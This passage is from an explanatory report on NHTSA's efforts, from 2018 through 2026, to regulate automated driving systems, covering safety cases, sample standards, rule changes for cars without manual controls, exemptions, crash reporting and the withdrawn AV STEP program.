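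*Proposal for putting the "Safety" back in the "S" of NHTSA* (2021), an engineer's summary of a comment on the notice, makes the most detailed case for this approach. The engineer wanted NHTSA to move in the long term from relying on tests to relying on safety cases that include testing. Manufacturers would define "safe," give their reasoning and evidence, and use data from the road to check that the case still held. In the meantime, they would have to disclose which industry standards each vehicle met. A company could say "we conform to ISO 26262" or admit that it conformed to no standard, but could not say that a standard had "inspired" its approach. The engineer noted that a company can conform to UL 4600 without showing technical information to any outsider. This protects trade secrets, but outsiders would have to rely mostly on the company's word.

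Several commenters therefore wanted an independent check. UL suggested that NHTSA review companies' processes and that outside organizations do some of the testing. The National Society of Professional Engineers wanted a licensed professional engineer to audit each company's risk assessment. Both stood to gain, because UL sells testing services and the society represents professional engineers. Their concern was still reasonable, because a company that writes its own safety case can choose goals it knows it can meet. The Center for Auto Safety, which had no business interest of this kind, wanted independent certifiers to approve each stage of the licensing system it had proposed in 2018. Consumer Reports (2026) later raised the same concern, urging NHTSA to provide for independent assessment if it adopted safety cases, because the US relies mainly on self-certification.

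The Alliance for Automotive Innovation accepted process measures only if they were voluntary, and wanted developers to choose whichever suited them. The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, said in its *Comments on the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Framework for Automated Driving* that none of the three standards was a sufficient basis for a federal standard on ADSs. The Safety Act is also an obstacle, because it requires federal standards to be objective, and two competent reviewers can disagree about whether a safety case is convincing. Yet NHTSA also doubted that its traditional standards could address some critical problems in perception, planning and control. The checks that might address those problems were therefore the hardest to write into a binding standard.

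### From voluntary disclosure to binding rules

NHTSA already encouraged developers to publish voluntary safety self-assessments covering 12 topics, such as cybersecurity and what the car does after a crash. Twenty-three had done so by June 2020. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation counted nearly 30 by the following April and called the approach "highly effective." The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB 2021), which investigates crashes but cannot regulate vehicles, disagreed and wanted NHTSA to make the assessments mandatory and evaluate them.

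NHTSA's notice described companies as doing significant safety analysis before they test on public roads. The NTSB called this "probably unrealistic," and its own crash investigations supported that doubt. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had turned off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them, and no federal standard prohibited this. In Las Vegas, the operator of a driverless shuttle had told NHTSA that a trained attendant would always be able to take over, but when the shuttle had a minor crash on its first day, the attendant could not easily reach the controller. These cases show that NHTSA could not assume companies were managing the risks properly, although they do not show how typical such lapses were.

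NHTSA also considered adding ADSs to the New Car Assessment Program, which gives new cars safety ratings. It said the rollover tests it added in 2001 and 2003 had encouraged carmakers to install electronic stability control. By model year 2006, 29 percent of vehicles had it, years before a standard required it. An ADS rating might come from an obstacle course with dummy vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. The carmakers objected that the ratings are for people buying cars, while the first ADSs would probably be in ride-hailing fleets. The NTSB preferred to use the program to test collision-avoidance systems, which could help human drivers immediately and later serve as a backup for an ADS.

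Guidance would be quicker to write and update than a standard, and could encourage developers to prepare safety cases, but nobody would have to follow it. NHTSA could make reporting mandatory. When it exempted Nuro's small delivery vehicle in 2020, it required reports on crashes and operations for the vehicle's whole life. It also sometimes required importers of noncompliant test vehicles to report near misses and ADS disengagements.

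Commenters disagreed about whether NHTSA could demand such data from everyone. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation said the agency had no authority to do so outside exemptions, a pilot program or an investigation. The Center for Auto Safety complained that NHTSA was still ignoring its 2018 petition for a reporting rule. Less than three months after the comment period closed, NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes.

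### Three sample standards

New standards for the ADS were at the far end of the range. They would apply only to vehicles that had an ADS and would not require anyone to install one. NHTSA described three examples without proposing any of them.

One was an **obstacle course** with varying weather, traffic and road conditions, and unpredictable road users. NHTSA admitted that no course could include every scenario an ADS might meet. Random scenarios would make it harder to cheat in the way NHTSA had feared in 2018, but two identical cars might then get different results. The carmakers opposed random scenarios and wanted NHTSA to accept a range of good responses, because an ADS may not react exactly the same way each time.

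UL wanted the course used alongside standardized simulations and a driving test in real traffic, like the one people take for a license. It expected conditions to vary somewhat between road tests, which is realistic but would be hard to reconcile with the legal requirement for repeatable results. The Center for Auto Safety suggested starting with simpler tests, some drawn from a list by a coalition of safety groups. An ADS would have to pass a "vision test," stop in a straight line on wet and dry pavement, take curves at its design speed, tell road from non-road, avoid pedestrians, and obey a police officer's hand signals. Failing would be a good reason to keep an ADS off public roads, although passing would not prove that it was safe in general.

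The second example was a **defensive-driving rule**, under which an ADS would have to follow a model such as MPrISM or Mobileye's so that it seldom got into situations where a crash was imminent. NHTSA might also require that the ADS be unable to operate outside its ODD. The carmakers said that risk-minimizing behavior needed more research before NHTSA considered such a rule. The NTSB wanted NHTSA to act on ODD limits immediately and to include Level 2 systems. It had recommended this in 2017 after a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, where a driver was using Tesla's Autopilot on a road outside its ODD. NHTSA declined to develop a way of verifying such limits, and a very similar fatal crash followed in Delray Beach in 2019.

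The third was a standard with **broadly worded performance requirements**. The brake standard has separate requirements for when the power assistance fails. If NHTSA treated sensing the same way, it might need different rules for the failure of cameras, radar and lidar, and would have to rewrite them as the technology changed. A broader standard might simply require an ADS to deal safely with real roads, including hazards and people who break traffic laws. The carmakers liked this approach, provided it applied to the whole vehicle. SAFE, the energy-security group that had supported the pilot program, also thought that NHTSA should help set safety goals but not tell companies how to meet them. But "safely" does not specify what to measure. NHTSA said that the requirements would have to be general "but still objective," and did not explain how to achieve both. The standard would also have to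 allow for ADSs with entirely different ODDs, and for software updates that change a car's ODD after certification.

### Was it too early for a standard?

NHTSA argued that it was too early to set a safety standard for automated driving systems (ADSs). It normally studies crash data to find out what needs regulating, then buys vehicles to check that a proposed test works. In 2020 it had little crash data on ADSs and no mature system to buy. A premature standard might measure the wrong thing, give the public false confidence, or divert developers from better designs. NHTSA also suggested that the Safety Act might prohibit a "precautionary" standard, because the agency did not know enough to write one that met the Act's conditions.

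Its main precedent was a standard for trucks and buses with air brakes. In the 1970s, NHTSA required them to stop in far shorter distances than existing trucks could, and without locking their wheels. To comply, manufacturers had to fit more powerful brakes and an antilock computer on each axle. The computers were unreliable, with reported failure rates well over 50 percent. When they failed, the stronger brakes made it easier to lock the wheels and lose control, and radio or other outside interference left some trucks with no brakes at all. In *Paccar v. NHTSA* (1978), a federal appeals court struck down the requirements because they were "neither reasonable nor practicable" at the time they took effect. The court said that NHTSA must make sure, with reasonable probability, that its rules do not make the roads more dangerous.

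But the notice also quoted a 1972 decision in a case brought by Chrysler, which held that NHTSA may issue standards that "require the development of new technology" and need not wait until a device is fully developed. The two decisions are compatible because NHTSA can require something new as long as it has good reason to think it will work safely by the time the rule takes effect. NHTSA had also written rules to protect people from shocks and explosions when it expected electric and natural-gas vehicles to arrive.

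*Paccar* is a weaker precedent for an ADS standard than the notice suggests. The brake rule in that case forced manufacturers to put unproven equipment on new trucks that could otherwise have used existing brakes. A standard that applied only to vehicles with an ADS would not require anyone to build such vehicles. It could still do harm, for example by requiring braking so sudden that other cars rear-ended the vehicle, so NHTSA would need evidence that its test rewarded safe driving. The Center for Auto Safety cited the same passage from *Paccar* to support a standard and argued that NHTSA should ensure ADSs at least "do no harm."

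The lack of data is a better argument, but NHTSA was partly responsible for it. The agency had not required companies to report on their road tests, despite earlier requests from the Center and the NTSB. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation agreed that data should come first and proposed gathering it through a pilot program and more exemptions. The Reason Foundation also favored using exemptions to gather data. Either method would miss companies that tested ADSs in ordinary, compliant cars, which need no exemption.

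NHTSA had no mature ADS to test, and more data would not have changed that. The carmakers thought that developing performance standards before such vehicles were widely available would be "very difficult, if not impossible." UL thought that NHTSA could base initial requirements on traffic law and the safety record of human drivers. This seems reasonable for basic abilities such as stopping for a pedestrian, since the need for them is clear without years of crash data. It helps much less with deciding how rarely an ADS must fail or designing a repeatable test for unusual situations.

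Until it had a standard, NHTSA planned to rely on its power to order recalls of vehicles with safety defects. The NTSB called this approach "misguided because it relies on waiting for problems to occur." It also doubted that NHTSA would find the problems promptly. It said NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot after the Williston crash had not thoroughly examined how drivers misused the system or whether Tesla's monitoring kept them attentive. The engineer who recommended safety cases said that NHTSA had too few specialists in software safety and that it did not routinely consider in its reports whether software might have caused a crash.

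## What became of the notices

As far as the public record shows, NHTSA never turned any of its three advance notices into a proposed rule. NHTSA planned to publish a withdrawal of the pilot program rulemaking (identifier number 2127-AL99) in July 2021, according to Creative Collaboration's *Alliance urges NHTSA to reconsider withdrawal from self-driving pilot program* (2021). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked the agency to keep the program, calling it part of a "long overdue" federal framework. It is unclear whether NHTSA ever published the withdrawal.

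The last known document on the 2019 testing notice (2127-AM00) is a 30-day extension of the comment period (NHTSA, 2019). The last known document on the December 2020 framework notice (2127-AM15) is also an extension, which NHTSA published in January 2021. There is no clear record that NHTSA withdrew either notice, merged it into other work or took it further.

NHTSA returned to the same subjects under new numbers, but it seldom referred to the notices. It cited none of the four in its July 2026 summary of recent work, *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). In a January 2026 request in the Federal Register (2026), it asked which tests were incompatible with new designs such as vehicles without manual controls, but did not mention that it had asked much the same in January 2018. The Virginia Tech research has a better documented connection to the later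 rules, because NHTSA said in December 2025 that it was still using the findings to revise its standards.

### Crash protection

NHTSA moved fastest on the crash protection standards, which the 2019 notice had left for later, and proposed changes to them on March 17, 2020. In a car with no steering wheel, the traditional driver's seat would have to meet the frontal protection requirements for a passenger, according to AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Issues Rulemaking for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*. GM had argued for this treatment in its 2018 petition.

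The final rule followed in 2022 and amended 13 standards. It also defined "manually operated driving controls." In *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley calls this definition the "linchpin" of the later proposals. The 13 standards were probably easier to adapt than the ones on brakes and stability control, since crash tests do not require anyone to drive the car.

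### The equipment standards

The crash avoidance standards, the subject of the 2019 notice, took much longer. In April 2025 the Transportation Department announced an "AV Framework," a policy program separate from the 2020 framework notice. Its aims were safe operation on public roads, fewer unnecessary rules, and commercial deployment. The regulatory agenda the department released that September listed three rulemakings for vehicles without manual controls, according to CarPro's *NHTSA Working to Standardize Automated Driving*. By July 2026 the agenda had eight, covering ten standards, according to Sidley's *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026).

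| Standard | Change for vehicles without manual controls | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Gear selection (No. 102) | No display of the gear position | Proposed March 2026 |
| Windshield defrosting and wiping (Nos. 103 and 104) | Neither standard applies | Proposed March 2026 |
| Tire information (No. 110) | Label goes on the left side if there is no "driver's side" | Proposed April 2026 |
| Light-vehicle brakes (No. 135) | No hand or foot controls | Proposed June 2026 |
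| Lighting (No. 108) | Simpler requirements | Proposed later in 2026 |
| Rear visibility (No. 111) | New requirements for detecting test objects | Planned |
| Stability control (No. 126) | Requirements that do not assume a steering wheel | Planned |
| Interior impact and crash protection (Nos. 201 and 208) | Changes to the sun visor requirement | Planned |

Most of the proposals follow the third of NHTSA's four options from 2019, to keep a requirement for conventional vehicles and exempt the others. NHTSA reasoned that windshield wipers and defrosters do not meet the same safety need when nobody has to see out to drive, and that manufacturers could still fit them. Sidley pointed out that Virginia Tech's second volume had suggested limiting these standards to vehicles that a human can drive.

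The planned rule on rear visibility would address a problem raised in the Google letter, the lack of a test for an ADS's rearward view. It would set "functional requirements" for detecting the cylinders that testers place behind a car.

Progress on stability control has been slower. It was one of the two worked examples in the 2019 notice, but by July 2026 NHTSA had not proposed a replacement for the test that uses a steering machine. In its agenda entry, NHTSA acknowledges that the standard assumes a driver with a steering wheel, but it does not choose another way to make the car swerve.

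The lighting proposal would mainly affect vehicles without manual controls and also remove outdated requirements, according to a short summary in PRIA's *NHTSA Extends Self-Driving Crash Report Requests*. NHTSA expects the changes together to make many exemptions unnecessary.

### The brake proposal

On June 26, 2026, NHTSA proposed dropping the foot-control requirement for cars without manual controls, more than ten years after Google asked about it. Such a car would need an on-board system to operate the service and parking brakes. A system that only someone outside the car could command would not qualify. The foot-control requirement would still apply to cars with manual controls, even if they have an ADS.

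The required stopping distances would stay the same. Testers measure them from the moment force reaches the brake pedal, but in a car without a pedal they would measure from the moment the electronic braking command goes out, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

NHTSA considers the two measurements equivalent. Neither shows whether an ADS brakes when it should, which was a concern for NHTSA in 2019. Sidley reports that the agency acknowledged its new proposal does not resolve this question.

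The proposal would also replace the pedal forces in the test procedure with the manufacturer's specifications for the brake input. Neither Sidley nor Crowell & Moring says that NHTSA chose one of its six test methods from 2019. The new specifications would set how strongly testers apply the brakes, but the command could presumably still come from a stored program or an external device. The ban on brakes that work only by remote command would not prevent external control during a test if the car could also brake on its own. Relying on manufacturers' figures would make NHTSA more dependent on their cooperation, which Stowe and colleagues had thought likely.

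NHTSA gave a clearer answer to its 2018 question about warning lights. It tentatively concluded that passengers need to know about a brake fault so they can decide whether to use the car, and it proposed making the light visible from every seat. It also asked whether a phone notification might work better. The light would no longer have to come on when the parking brake is set, because the automated driving system keeps track of that itself.

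In the proposal, NHTSA said it "is taking no position at this time" on how passengers should be able to tell the car to stop in an emergency, or how the ADS should respond. It plans to handle problems through its power over safety defects, and later through standards for the ADS.

AAMVA (2026), the association of state officials who license drivers and register vehicles, thought NHTSA should settle this question first. It wanted cars to keep manual brakes that passengers and emergency workers could use, and wanted those brakes to take priority over remote commands. It agreed with NHTSA that cars should not rely on remote braking alone, and said remote operators should hold suitable licenses.

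The association is right that the proposal removes one way to stop a car without requiring another. But moving a stalled car out of the way also takes steering and power, so a brake pedal alone would not let a firefighter do it. In July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that emergency crews do not bring "extra people to drive the vehicle off" and called on companies to stop their cars from interfering, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

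### Exemptions in the meantime

Until these changes become final, a company that wants to sell cars without a brake pedal, or carry paying passengers in them, needs an exemption. NHTSA has granted few for commercial use. In February 2020 it exempted Nuro's low-speed delivery vehicle from the requirements for mirrors and a standard windshield, and from a limit on how long the backup camera's image can stay on screen.

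GM had less success, withdrawing its 2018 petition in 2020 and a second one, filed in 2022, in October 2024, according to the Reuters reporter Shepardson. Ford also abandoned a July 2021 petition, according to NHTSA's *Ford Motor Company* notice. In March 2026 NHTSA asked for comments on a request from Amazon-owned Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis built without manual controls. NHTSA's July summary mentioned no decision.

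In that summary, NHTSA conceded that its usual process had "proven inadequate" for handling these applications on time. The agency had tried to write fixed terms for a vehicle's whole life, although software updates could change where and how fast the vehicle drove. Since June 2025, it has been able to make continued oversight a permanent condition of the exemption and put the operating details in a separate authorization. A company might start with slow cars in one neighborhood and later ask to expand.

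The new process should be faster, and it lets NHTSA tighten the terms if problems appear. But the public may have less say, because the law requires a comment period on the original application and NHTSA described no such step for later authorizations.

NHTSA also published interim guidance on what to put in an application, including a section for vehicles with an ADS. In July 2026 it asked for comments on how to make the guidance more useful and what else to improve in the application process. These questions are narrower than those of December 2020, when NHTSA asked how to judge the safety of an ADS.

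NHTSA settled a legal dispute from the pilot notice in April 2025, when it began accepting applications for research and demonstration exemptions under section 30114 for vehicles built in the United States. It had previously limited these exemptions to imports because its regulations covered only those vehicles, but it now thought the limit gave companies that built cars abroad an unfair advantage. From 2016 through 2025, it exempted more than 460 imported vehicles with an ADS for projects in 31 states. It granted the first demonstration exemption for American-built automated vehicles in August 2025.

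The Competitive Enterprise Institute and Securing America's Future Energy had favored this reading of the law in 2018, and the Center for Auto Safety had called it a loophole. NHTSA is preparing a rule to write the reading into its regulations. Established manufacturers already had another option. A law passed in December 2015 lets companies that were selling certified vehicles in the United States at the time test noncompliant ones on public roads, as long as they do not sell them afterwards.

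### Crash reports and AV STEP

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes involving an automated driving system (ADS) or a Level 2 driver-assistance system. Until then it had learned of such crashes from the news, the police or companies that reported them voluntarily. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation had argued that spring that NHTSA could not demand data from everyone. NHTSA based the order on its Safety Act powers to gather information, which it uses to look for defects.

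An April 2025 amendment removed some minor crashes and duplicate reports from the crash-reporting requirement, and companies with no crashes no longer had to say so every month. From mid-June 2025 to the end of the year, NHTSA received reports of 517 crashes involving an ADS and 787 involving Level 2 systems. Its follow-up with companies contributed to seven investigations and prompted seven recalls by July 2026. NHTSA is working on a rule to make the requirement permanent.

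The reports help NHTSA find defects, but they cannot show how safe the vehicles are without mileage figures. The pilot program might have collected those figures. In January 2025, NHTSA said there was little public information even on how many vehicles with an ADS were on the road. NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025) proposed a voluntary national program, known as AV STEP, to fill some of these gaps.

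Developers, manufacturers and fleet operators could join AV STEP whether or not their vehicles needed an exemption. Its first level was for vehicles with a trained person ready to intervene, and its second was for vehicles without one. Applicants would have to write a safety case and have an independent organization assess it. Once admitted, they would send NHTSA regular reports and reports of particular events, and the agency would publish much of this information. Admission would mean that a company had followed well-documented engineering processes and had the resources to manage risks, but NHTSA stressed that it would not be an assurance of safety.

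AV STEP shared much with the 2018 pilot program, including reporting duties and a route to exemptions. But the proposal's discussion of NHTSA's legal powers cites the pilot notice only in a footnote on collecting safety data, which is not enough to show that one program grew out of the other. AV STEP's independent assessment would have met a demand that UL and others made in 2021, but this does not prove a connection either.

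NHTSA withdrew AV STEP on June 26, 2026, the day it published the brake proposal. It had wanted to oversee a large share of ADS operations, but the comments convinced it that few companies would join. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which had asked NHTSA five years earlier to save the pilot program, said the reporting burden would probably outweigh the benefits for most applicants. The ACES Mobility Coalition, another industry group, also said the program would bring unnecessary reports and new operating restrictions with no real gain in safety.

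The National Safety Council, by contrast, wanted the program to be mandatory, arguing that "unproven" technology should not operate on public roads where conditions are unpredictable. Commenters also disagreed about the independent assessors, which NHTSA considered essential to the program, and about how far a federal program should displace state oversight.

NHTSA's prediction of low participation is believable. A company with a compliant car could already operate it without federal approval, so joining would have added paperwork for little benefit. Exemptions were the main practical benefit, and in 2025 NHTSA had made them easier to get outside the program. The National Safety Council's proposal to make the program mandatory would have solved the participation problem, but it went much further than what NHTSA had proposed. NHTSA also cited its progress on other ADS projects as a reason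 for the withdrawal.

### Another attempt at a driving standard

When NHTSA proposed AV STEP, it still held, as it had in 2020, that the "data, methods, and metrics" for an ADS standard did not exist. Fourteen months later, on March 10, 2026, it announced that it was starting work on performance requirements for these systems and expected them to become one or more federal standards.

In the July 2026 agenda, the first step is a request for public comment on how to assess the safety of vehicles with an ADS. NHTSA then expects to identify "behavioral competencies" (things an ADS must be able to do on the road) and develop objective, practicable and repeatable tests for them. It also plans to find ways to predict and track safety outcomes for each competency. The tests would account for how a company intends to use its vehicles and where the ADS would be the sole driver.

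Recent failures suggest what some of the competencies might be. Claims Journal reported that Waymo, the country's largest robotaxi operator, recalled thousands of cars and suspended freeway driving after its vehicles drove through construction zones at speed. Its cars had also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses.

In 2020 NHTSA asked about sensing, perception, planning and control separately, and about how developers manage risk. The agenda entry instead concentrates on what the vehicle does. This is closer to the whole-vehicle testing that the carmakers wanted in 2021 and to the basic driving tests that the Center for Auto Safety suggested. NHTSA would still have to make a test repeatable without letting developers design the car around it. Morrison wants a standard under which a manufacturer can "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies, and a fixed test would serve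 that goal better than a varied one.

However, on June 24, 2026 the United States voted for a United Nations regulation on ADSs that includes process measures. It requires manufacturers to have a safety management system, submit a safety case and monitor their vehicles after deployment. Countries that belong to the underlying agreement are expected to start adopting such regulations in their own law, but they can give notice that they are unable to. To adopt this one, NHTSA would have to reconcile the safety case with the Safety Act's requirement that standards be objective, a difficulty already apparent in 2020.

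NHTSA is also drafting its first major safety guidance for ADS developers since 2017, according to its *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*. Guidance could come sooner than a standard, but companies would not have to follow it.

Morrison wants to finish the performance requirements before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Sidley doubted this would happen because the work had not yet reached a proposed rule. NHTSA estimated in 2018 that a new standard takes at least six to eight years.
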